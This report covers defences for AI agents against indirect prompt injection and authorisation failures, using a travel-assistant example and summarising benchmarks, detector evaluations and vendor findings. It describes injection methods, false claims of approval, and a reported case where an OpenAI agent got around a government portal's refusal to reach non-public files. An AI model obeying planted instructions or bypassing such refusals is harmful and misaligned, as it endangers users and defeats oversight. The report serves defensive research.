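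Extraction with the trigger check reduced attack success to below 1% on both models and to zero on a third, Llama 3.1 70B. But it also made Qwen3 complete 37 fewer tasks when there was no attack. Most of the travel company's customers are harmless, so the defence would regularly disrupt ordinary requests in order to stop a rare attack.

The trigger check causes much of the loss. With extraction alone, Qwen3 completed 62 tasks. It completed 70 when the extracting model could also read the conversation so far, and attack success still averaged only about 0.9% over the three styles. The same context made the two other models complete fewer tasks, so a company would have to test this setting on its own model.

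The language model that extracts the data also reads the hostile text, so an attack could manipulate it too. Yu and colleagues used only three standard attack styles, and none targeted the extraction step. If a tool's output has a fixed format, the travel company can avoid this risk by using ordinary code to copy the needed fields. The agent would also fail fewer tasks than if a model picked out the fields, as long as the developers know in advance what each task needs.

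Some planted text looks like the data the agent requested. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay a doctor, but the contact record contains an attacker's email address instead of the doctor's. The attack passes both steps because the address has the right format and the agent makes only the payment the user asked for. For the same reason, extraction would pass on the false account if the hotel could edit the "refund_to" field.

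Ana may also ask whether the hotel knows she will arrive late. The answer is in the special requests field, so the assistant has to read the hotel's free text after all.

### Marking results and hardening instructions

Nguyen and colleagues tested defences that only change the prompt. They used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had often failed, so without a defence, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average across five models. That rate is far above INFUSE's overall mean, and the defences would produce smaller reductions on a typical mix of tasks.

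Hardened instructions worked best, lowering the average to 14.3%. With this defence, the application puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only the bracketed text. After every tool result, it adds a reminder to ignore any instructions in the result.

Provenance delimiters lowered the average by 32.5 points, to 25.7%. They work like the markers around retrieved passages, but also label the kind of text, such as file content or terminal output. A reminder follows each result.

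A third method had the model paraphrase each result as neutral facts before acting on it. This lowered the average by only 16.3 points and made two of the five models slightly more vulnerable. Two off-the-shelf safety classifiers also did much worse than hardened instructions.

The delimiters in INFUSE helped far more than those in Yu and colleagues' test, where attack success on gpt-oss-120b fell only from 26.5% to 23.3%. The models, attacks and defences all differed. INFUSE's defence also included a reminder after each tool result, which may have contributed more than the delimiters.

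The defences changed how often models completed the user's task under attack, but the effect varied by model. Hardened instructions raised the completion rate by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, probably because it spent less effort on the attackers' tasks. They raised the rate by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. These differences are approximate because some runs with a defence covered fewer tasks than the runs without one.

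Nguyen and colleagues measured these changes only in attacked runs. The 720 harmless runs in INFUSE had no defence, so they don't show how many ordinary tasks would fail with hardened instructions. Some could fail, because tool results sometimes contain directions that the agent should follow. If the refund tool returns an error with an instruction to supply a reason code, an assistant that ignores every instruction in tool output may not complete Ana's refund.

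### Attacks found on the web and for sale

The best count of planted instructions on public websites comes from an academic paper, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026). It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases and, after checking the matches, confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400 instructions on 11,700 pages. A search for known phrases misses new wording, so the real number is probably higher.

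Many of these instructions have purposes other than attacking users. In the crawl, site operators had written 81% of them on their own sites. Of the full set, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal which visitors were bots, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. An agent that obeys these instructions may still give its user a wrong answer.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata. In 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages, smaller models followed up to 8% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. A web tool that strips the structure may therefore remove clues that help a model recognise the text as data.

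The remaining evidence comes from security vendors, which sell protection against these attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler found on live websites. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat it as the genuine site. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

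Zscaler then ran its own agent on the sites, using 26 different models. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two others rated the fake cryptocurrency site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the site with the genuine one. The sites were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, so they don't show how many users' agents have paid.

Vendors have also found hostile tool descriptions and skill files. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It reported prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that it had flagged as suspicious, not of all those it examined. Ox Security also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publisher's own infrastructure, where customers can't verify the code.

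Criminals may be starting to sell tools for indirect injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the vendor Proofpoint saw such tools on closed criminal forums. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they cost $150 a month and hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. The advertisements don't show whether the tools work or how many people have bought them.

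## Failures of agent authorisation

Ana logs in to a travel site, gives the assistant her brother's booking number and asks when his flight lands. The assistant calls the booking tool, whose reply includes his flight times and the address of his hotel. The company has now shown one customer's booking to another, even though the conversation contains no jailbreak or planted instruction and an attack detector would be correct to let it through.

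The booking tool connects to the database through a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. The company lets this account read every booking because the assistant serves every customer. The database confirms that the service account may read the brother's record, but no code checks whether Ana is allowed to read it.

### Authentication, authorisation and the confused deputy

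Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that person or program may have what it asks for. Ana's password proves that she is Ana, but gives her no right to her brother's itinerary. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can likewise hold a valid token (data that proves its identity or rights to another system) and still lack authority for a particular request.

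Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. On a shared computer, users could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory, as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

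When the assistant reads the brother's booking for Ana, it is a confused deputy, because it uses the company's rights on her behalf. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) argue in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* that an agent under injection is also a confused deputy, because it holds the user's authority while an attacker's text steers it. For example, a hotel employee could plant a note telling the assistant to cancel Ana's December flight. The assistant would then use Ana's rights on the employee's behalf, and a check on what Ana may do wouldn't stop it, because she may cancel her own flight.

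### The three-way permission rule

To cover both cases, an application can require three sets of permissions to overlap:

allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

Suppose the database holds 40,000 bookings. Ana owns three and has asked about one, a hotel that closed for repairs. If the only limit is the agent's rights, the assistant can read all 40,000 bookings while handling her request. If Ana's rights also apply, it can read only her three, which protects her brother. Limiting access further to the task's scope leaves only the hotel booking, which also protects her December flight from the hotel's note.

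The agent's own permissions still apply when the person instructing it has broader ones. If a company limits its assistant to refunds of 300 euros, the assistant can't pay 450 euros, even when asked by a supervisor who is allowed to approve that amount. This rule is a form of least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its current job needs.

User rights and agent rights usually already exist as records in login and access systems, but the task's scope often doesn't. Ana's request specifies one booking and one outcome. Surapani and colleagues give a less specific example, in which a user tells an agent to "triage these tickets". This gives the agent a goal but doesn't specify which tickets it may close, whom it may email or when its permission ends. A person or program has to turn the goal into limits that code can check.

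### A check on each proposed tool call

The application can apply the rule at the moment when the model has proposed a tool call and the code hasn't yet run it. Security engineers call a component that checks every such action a reference monitor. For the refund on Ana's hotel, it would work through five steps:

1. **Identity.** It takes Ana's customer number from her login session, not from the conversation, where anyone could claim to be her.
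2. **Resource.** It looks up who owns the booking in the call.
3. **Arguments.** It compares the amount with what Ana paid and the destination with her original card.
4. **Task.** It checks that a refund on this booking belongs to the request she made.
5. **Decision.** It allows the call, denies it or asks a person.

| Proposed call | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read Ana's closed-hotel booking | Hers, and the subject of her request | Allow |
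| Read her brother's booking | Not hers | Deny |
| Refund 212 euros to her original card | Right booking, amount and card | Allow |
| Refund 450 euros for her cancelled flight, when she asks for it | Above the assistant's limit | Ask a member of staff |
| Cancel her December flight | Hers, but not part of her request | Ask Ana |

The first three steps need only ordinary database lookups. For the fourth, the application should record the scope before the assistant reads any outside text, so that the hotel's note can't influence the scope.

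Checking each call separately can miss harm that builds up across calls. If an agent issues three 150-euro refunds for the same booking, each one passes a 300-euro limit even though they total 450 euros, so the monitor also needs to keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues list limits on cumulative effects among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

### Shared accounts and delegated tokens

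The travel company can put these checks in its own code, but a developer who adds a fourth tool may forget them. It is safer to also give the booking database the identity of the customer the assistant is serving, so that the database can enforce the checks too.

A shared service account hides which user the assistant is acting for. Many such accounts use a static API key, a fixed secret that works for anyone who holds it. Surapani and colleagues note that the system receiving the key can't tell whether a call came from the intended agent, came from a compromised one, or was caused by an injection. A delegated token records that the assistant is acting for Ana. The database could then refuse to return her brother's booking even if the assistant's code never checked whether she was allowed to see it.

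OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar, issues such tokens with a scope and an expiry time. But its ordinary scopes are too broad to express a task. For example, "email.send" permits sending email to anyone, for any purpose. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds details of a specific transaction, which could include Ana's booking number and a maximum refund. According to Surapani and colleagues, the unsolved part is translating a request in everyday language into those details.

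The company can also issue permissions only when they're needed. The assistant would start with an identity that has no access to customer data. When it proposes a refund, a separate service would check the request and issue a token that works only for that booking and expires once the task ends. An injection in Ana's next conversation could not use a leftover refund permission. This approach suits single requests better than recurring ones. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day. The agent loses much of its value if it has to request access each time.

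Passing work to a second agent can accidentally widen permissions. The main agent may describe only part of Ana's request, and the second agent may then call a tool with credentials that identify the software but not Ana. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on. The main agent could give the second agent a macaroon that works for only one booking and expires after five minutes.

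A check on the booking tool is not enough to keep customers' data separate. If the assistant saves the brother's address in a memory that all sessions share, Ana may receive it next week without any call to the database. The company can label each memory and search index entry with its owner and filter by that label before anything reaches the model. Telling the model to keep customers' details apart leaves the decision to the model, which the check is supposed to constrain.

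Standards for agent identity are still incomplete. Surapani and colleagues cite a draft that treats agents as software with delegated authority, and say there is no widely adopted vocabulary for stating what a person has authorised an agent to do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets users restrict tools task by task or grant access once, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that its security depends on how carefully each developer implements these controls. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite found that MCP servers often run with broad access to the computer that hosts them. The Forum considers NIST's existing security frameworks relevant to the infrastructure around agents, but lists identity management for the agents themselves as an open problem.

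### Permission claimed in untrusted text

If the assistant refuses to show Ana her brother's booking, she might reply that he said it was fine. That could be true, but the company can't verify it from her message. Her brother would have to grant her access through his own account, which would add a record that the authorisation check can read.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction on agents that help run computer networks. The agent receives a legitimate task and a piece of operational text, such as a ticket or a log, and proposes one tool call. In the attack scenarios, the text contains a request for something unsafe, usually a configuration change. Weak attacks include an instruction to skip approval. Most strong attacks include a claim that approval exists, for example from a manager, a vendor or an emergency procedure.

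The real approvals are in a separate record that the attacker can't edit. A policy gate, written as ordinary code, allows a change only if that record shows an open maintenance window and an active approval for that tool, device and configuration. Otherwise the gate substitutes a safe action, such as fetching logs. Shayoni and colleagues compared the gate with other defences on three small open models, with 80 attack scenarios per model and ten legitimate changes.

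| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% | not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% | not tested |
| Configuration tool always blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 100% |

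False claims of approval worked better than blunt commands against every defence that relied on a model's judgment. The second check did comparatively well because its model didn't receive the hostile text, but that model also had no access to the approval record.

Blocking the configuration tool prevented every unsafe change, but also every legitimate one. All the attacks that aimed to expose sensitive information still succeeded, because the agent could look up the network's internal layout. Similarly, a company that blocks only refunds would still risk exposing customer data if its booking tool can read every record.

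The gate allowed none of the 240 attacks, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 1.58%. This result is largely due to the design, since the attacks lacked the records that the gate requires. It confirms that the code enforces the policy, but it doesn't measure how often real approval records are wrong. In a separate test, the gate allowed ten valid changes and blocked 90 calls whose approval records didn't match in one or two fields. If an attacker can edit the record, or staff leave an old approval open, the gate will allow the wrong change. The scenarios were synthetic and each covered only one step, so they didn't include cases where the result of a harmless lookup influences a later action.

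### AIRGuard and the cost of inferring a task's scope

A network change usually comes with an approval record, but most requests to an agent don't. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that derives the limits it enforces from the user's task.

AIRGuard first translates each proposed call into a common form that states what kind of action it is, what it would act on, what effect it would have and which text most directly prompted it. It compares this with a record of the agent's current authority:

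α = (issuer, subject, scope, ttl, A, G)

The issuer is whoever granted the authority, and AIRGuard rejects any grant that comes from a web page or tool result. The subject is the agent or session that holds the authority, and the scope lists the targets it covers. The ttl is how long the authority lasts, A is the set of permitted kinds of action, and G specifies how to handle a call that A doesn't cover. A later step can narrow the authority but never widen it.

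AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive calls. If the estimate is high, it may ask the user, isolate the action or block it, but it never permits a call that the authority doesn't cover, however low the estimate. It uses a log of earlier steps to catch sequences such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks through skill files and helper scripts, while DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks in areas such as finance and telecoms. Each benchmark also has 50 harmless tasks. Of the two rival defences, ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports an action, and MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked to see whether it makes the same calls. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

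| Defence | Attack success, AgentTrap | Harmless tasks completed, AgentTrap | Attack success, DTAP-150 | Harmless tasks completed, DTAP-150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 88% | 7% | 90% |
| ARGUS | 5.5% | 88% | 1% | 56% |
| MELON | 25.3% | 92% | 7% | 42% |
| AIRGuard | 5.5% | 84% | 1% | 72% |

On AgentTrap, AIRGuard blocked most attacks with little downside. ARGUS did slightly better with this model, but with two OpenAI models, attacks succeeded 22% and 25% of the time against ARGUS, compared with 9% and 10% against AIRGuard. Several of AIRGuard's developers also helped create AgentTrap, so the DTAP-150 results are a more independent test.

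Those results are less favourable. Six more of the 100 malicious tasks were stopped with AIRGuard than without a defence, but the agent completed nine fewer of the 50 harmless tasks, and harmless requests would be far more common in real traffic.

Some of AIRGuard's protection may come from the same overblocking. In one published case, an attacker tried to make the agent produce a misleading ranking of vendors. AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading one vendor file but allowed seven other reads, and the ranking never appeared. A guard can stop a task this way without identifying what is wrong with it. When attacks on the OpenAI models succeeded, the most common reason was that AIRGuard had not identified the decisive action as risky.

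Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy into the prompt without enforcing it in code. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this lowered attack success from 22% to 17% without affecting harmless tasks, of which the agent completed 86%. The full monitor lowered attack success to 4%, but the agent completed only 75% of harmless tasks. Enforcement therefore provided most of the protection, but it also caused the drop in completed tasks. It requires AIRGuard to inspect each action before it happens, which AIRGuard can't do if a tool hides its real effects on a supplier's server.

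### Deterministic monitors on two real models

Aljumaily and colleagues compared four monitors of increasing strictness. All four are deterministic, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same decision. The simplest monitor checks only whether the task may use a given tool. The next two also check the tool's inputs, one naively and one more carefully. The strictest permits only the specific actions the task needs and restricts where confidential data may go.

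The team wrote 33 variations on harmful calls, such as adding a recipient to a list of addresses. The tool-only monitor would have let through 27 of them, the naive input check 18, the careful input check 6 and the strictest monitor 1. A company with the right policy can still lose much of its protection because its code compares addresses or file paths badly.

They then ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks for each defence. Behind the strictest monitor, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The models were no more resistant than before, but the monitor blocked most of the calls they proposed.

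A detector combined with spotlighting did even better on the larger model, where no attack succeeded, but 10% of attacks succeeded on the smaller one. The attacks were fixed, and nobody adapted them to the detector. They also didn't reveal the difference between the naive and careful input checks, which performed about equally because the models didn't try other ways of writing a forbidden input.

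The larger model completed 99% of its harmless tasks with or without the strictest monitor. This looks much better than AIRGuard's result, but Aljumaily and colleagues gave the monitor the same list of authorised actions that they used to score the results, for 13 tasks they had written themselves. NetInjectBench similarly gave its gate an accurate approval record. Together with AIRGuard's lower success on harmless tasks, these results suggest that enforcing a correct scope disrupts little legitimate work, and that most of the difficulty lies in working out what an ordinary request authorises.

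### Restricting destinations and separating the planner from the reader

For some actions, the company can set a fixed scope for every task. For example, a destination allow-list can limit an email tool to the address on the customer's account.

In planner/reader separation, one model plans the task and calls the tools but never receives raw outside text. A second model, which has no tools or secrets, reads the hotel's note and returns the information the planner needs. The note can mislead the reader, but the reader can't send an email or reveal secrets.

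In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a recipient allow-list and a separated agent against a web page that tried to make an agent reveal a secret, and leakage was 0% with each. A closed allow-list achieves this by construction, but it also blocks legitimate messages to anyone not on it. The separated agent still completed 90% of its normal work.

The CaMeL defence turns the user's request into a small program before the agent reads outside data. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks the value against a policy before using it in a tool call. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result in which agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence.

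The reader can still pass on false information, such as a wrong cancellation deadline, so the refund code still needs a trusted record of the terms.

### Approval fatigue

When a monitor can't tell whether an action fits the task, it can ask a person to decide. The request should show the recipient and amount from the tool call, because a summary written by the model may repeat the attacker's explanation.

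People who receive many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may ignore the prompts or click through them, which creates only an illusion of oversight.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with a reviewer who starts with a 90% chance of catching a harmful request. Each earlier request multiplies that chance by 0.93, so after ten requests it falls to 0.9 × 0.93¹⁰, or about 44%. A reviewer who never tired and stayed at 90% would still miss at least one of ten harmful requests 65% of the time.

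In the simulation, an agent under an attacker's full control always got a severe action approved when the reviewer was the only barrier. Denying every request after the first reduced this to 17% of runs. With the strictest monitor in front of the reviewer, no severe action got through, whether or not requests were capped.

These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire, and no real reviewers took part. When the simulated system also asked for approval of minor actions after the agent had read untrusted text, its requests rose to 0.57 per harmless task. At that rate, a travel company with 5,000 tasks a day would generate about 2,850 requests a day. It could reduce this number by letting code handle clear cases, such as a refund of the right amount to the original card.

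### Agents that exceed their scope without an attacker

Agents also make unauthorised calls when nobody has tampered with their input. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran harmless tasks without a defence, Qwen2.5-1.5B made unauthorised calls in 40% of runs. The strictest monitor blocked all of these calls, and the share of tasks completed rose from 50% to 71% because the model's errors no longer disrupted its work. The larger Qwen model made no such calls, so more capable models may be less prone to this mistake.

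More capable agents can exceed their scope with more serious consequences. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June. At the time, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials said the portal blocked the agent's request and the agent then got around the restriction.

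OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australian officials said the portal held aggregated statistics. The government said OpenAI learned of the access in August but didn't report it until 10 September. Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems hadn't detected the breach.

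None of these accounts describes a hostile instruction. The agent was trying to answer a legitimate question, and the files may well have helped. Under the three-way rule that makes no difference, because OpenAI had no right to the files and so couldn't give its agent that right.

A monitor on the agent's side might have had trouble recognising which files were private, but it could have used the portal's refusal as a signal. Ordinary code could block further requests to a site after a refusal until a person has reviewed them. This would sometimes interrupt harmless work, such as a retry after a login expires. The portal also needed to enforce its restriction on every route to the files, because it couldn't rely on visitors to run a monitor.

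### Harm within granted permissions

All the attacks that got past Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor came from one task. The agent had permission to write a status report, and the planted text made it write a false one. The tool, the file and the user were all correct, so stricter input checks would not have helped. In the travel assistant, the equivalent might be a permitted email to Ana with a fraudulent link.

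Authorisation checks examine tool calls, so they also cannot catch harm in the reply itself, such as a false cancellation deadline or advice on getting a weapon past airport screening.

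## Whether a guardrail that works on one path works on another

Suppose the travel company has a detector that works well on customers' messages. A developer could also run it on suppliers' PDFs and booking records with a small code change, but published tests suggest it may work much worse there. Companies that sell guardrails already treat the paths separately.

### How Microsoft and NVIDIA divide the paths

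Prompt Shields, the attack detection feature in Microsoft's Foundry platform, has two checks. The check for user prompt attacks runs only on user input. The check for document attacks, which are instructions hidden in third-party content, runs on both user input and tool responses.

The user check recognises four kinds of attack: attempts to change the system's rules, invented turns of conversation, role-play and encoded text. The document check recognises the same four, plus six kinds of command defined by their effect, such as commands to steal data, defraud the user or spread malware.

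Neither list covers a breach of one company's own policy, such as the travel company's refund limit.

How well these checks work also depends on how the application builds its prompts. Microsoft says in its documentation for the older Foundry portal that guardrails perform better when they can distinguish system input, user input and the assistant's output, and it asks developers to format prompts accordingly. If a developer pastes a PDF passage into Ana's message without marking it, the check will have more difficulty distinguishing the passage from what Ana wrote.

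Some protections for documents also stop working when a company moves from a plain model to an agent. Foundry's version of spotlighting encodes documents before the model reads them, but Microsoft doesn't support it for agents. A developer can include it in a guardrail and assign that guardrail to an agent, but the setting will have no effect.

Microsoft suggests two ways to deal with false alarms. One is to log detections without blocking anything, but agents don't support that setting either. The other is to exempt trusted sources from document scanning. If the travel company exempted its booking tool because the company owns the database, nothing would scan the hotel's special requests.

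NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library has more kinds of checks, which it calls rails. The two tool checks in the table belong to IORails, a separate engine that NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes.

| NVIDIA check | What it examines | What it could miss in the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input rails | The user's message | A planted sentence in a booking record |
| Retrieval rails | Retrieved passages | The same sentence, if a tool returns it |
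| Tool result validation | Whether the result belongs to an earlier call, has the right tool name and is well formed | A planted sentence in a well-formed record |
| Tool call validation | Whether the tool is allowed and its inputs have the right format | A valid booking number that belongs to Ana's brother |
| Output rails | The text of the reply | A refund call that the model returns without any text |

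Outside IORails, a developer can easily overlook the tools. NVIDIA warns that tool messages don't pass through input rails, so a tool can return unsafe content unchecked by those rails. NVIDIA's add-on for tool-calling agents applies rails only to the content field of each message, and the inputs to a tool call are in another field. If the model called the email tool with a customer's passport number in the body, neither the input rails nor the output rails would examine it.

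Amazon Web Services says that model-level guardrails don't cover the inputs to a tool call. Its Strands Agents kit lets a developer run a check just before the call. That check could be a text filter or a lookup of who owns the booking. The lookup gives the same answer whether Ana, a PDF or a hotel's note prompted the call, so it carries over from one path to another, which may not be true of a text filter.

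### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen openly available text detectors on three benchmarks to test how well they carry over. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and programming answers, so it resembles document injection. AgentDojo and τ-bench supply tool results. τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, so parts of it closely resemble the travel assistant's work.

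To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool results that were certain to be harmless. Both agent benchmarks list the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the results. This produced 339 harmless results from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. A simpler method, searching each output for the attack text, had missed every example of one attack because AgentDojo rearranges long lines when it formats its results.

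AgentDojo includes attacks and places to insert them. τ-bench has neither, so Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write.

A detector gives each text a score, and the operator blocks texts that score above a chosen threshold. To measure detection at 1% false positives, Liu set this threshold for each detector and benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items, then counted the attacks it caught. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless items as in the test, which gives the detectors a small advantage they wouldn't have in use.

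Liu also tested two general language models as judges. Each judge was given the user's request and one tool output, and had to decide whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The table shows the judges and seven of the detectors. The last two columns use each detector's default threshold.

| Detector or judge | BIPIA attacks caught at 1% false positives | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% | τ-bench attacks caught at 1% | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged by default | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged by default |
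|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
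| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% | not reported | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | not reported | 5.4% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA but thirteenth out of fifteen on AgentDojo, so the BIPIA result alone could easily mislead a buyer. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guardrails in 2025 and concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

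At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. It scored many harmless outputs as highly as the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let the harmless ones through also missed nearly all the attacks.

To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every possible pair of detectors. Leaving ties aside, it is

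correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings of detectors have a correlation of 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. The correlation between the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings was 0.01, so a detector that beat another on BIPIA had about a 50% chance of also beating it on AgentDojo.

The correlation was 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. At 0.28, about 64% of detector pairs kept their order from one benchmark to the other. With fifteen detectors, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. A weak relationship may exist, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a product.

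The low figure for the two agent benchmarks also shows that the path alone doesn't explain how a detector performs. Both benchmarks consist of tool results, yet Prismor fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron rose from 20.1% to 95.2%. A detector's performance on tool results in general may therefore not predict how it will handle the travel company's own booking records.

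Results can also change between versions of one product. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 gives separate scores for injections and jailbreaks, which Liu added together to measure indirect injection. Prompt Guard 1 caught more BIPIA attacks than either size of Prompt Guard 2, but far fewer on the agent benchmarks. A company that upgraded would probably be better protected against injection through tool results, but could be less protected against injection through documents.

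Some of these percentages are imprecise because the AgentDojo test had only 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determined the 1% threshold. For the Llama judge, a few harmless outputs with high scores made the threshold so unstable that the 95% confidence interval for its 55.3% result runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard's result is clearly poor, with an interval of 0.0% to 4.4%.

Liu used Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, and has published the code and scores so others can check them.

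### What the detectors learned from

Liu attributes the results to the form of the text that developers trained on. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These are complete emails, tables and programming answers, some with an attack inserted. The data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, but none from the half that Liu used for testing.

PIGuard's developers trained it on one half of BIPIA and tested it on the other, so the test attacks weren't in its training data. But both halves came from the same source, and the attacks sit inside the same kinds of email and table. Splitting a benchmark this way is normal practice, and the resulting score shows how well a detector handles more text of a familiar kind.

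PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool results. Liu had planted all 62 in τ-bench product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on the wording gave it no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

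Only nine attacks were new to PIGuard, and they may have been easier to detect than the other 53, so the comparison can't rule out that familiar wording helps a little. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that a detector only needs a longer list of known attacks.

Horizon-Labs's developers trained the detector on public collections of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the five relevant collections and found none of the three benchmarks' attack texts. Horizon-Labs nevertheless led both agent benchmarks and came third on BIPIA. A detector can therefore work well on data its developers never used, at least when the attacks take a similar form. Liu's search could find only exact copies, however, so paraphrased attacks may have been in the training data.

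But training a guardrail on agent data doesn't guarantee that it will catch attacks on agents. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on such data, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, while Prismor, which was fine-tuned on ordinary prompts, caught 72.2%. Liu points out that AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, which is also how many users phrase a direct prompt injection. The instructions in τ-bench's product names are less blatant, and Prismor missed most of them.

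A detector for typed messages may recognise a planted command that sounds like one a user would type. It might miss a polite note from the hotel employee about an outside refund check, like the one in Ana's booking.

Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for this kind of audit. For the other thirteen, Liu had to rely on what the developers chose to disclose.

### Attacks that most detectors miss

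BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, and most detectors did well on some groups but not others. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question, but only 16% of one kind of code attack. The Qwen judge caught 61% of those code attacks, but only 1% of the attacks that changed the answer.

Most detectors did worst on attacks that contained an instruction to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other detector or judge caught at most 20%. These might be the least urgent attacks for the travel company, since a task such as writing a poem doesn't involve a payment, but they would still disrupt a customer's request.

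Liu asked the judges about unwanted actions and tasks, which may explain why they missed attacks that only changed the answer. Liu tried only one version of the instructions. With a broader question, the judges might have caught more attacks, but probably with more false alarms.

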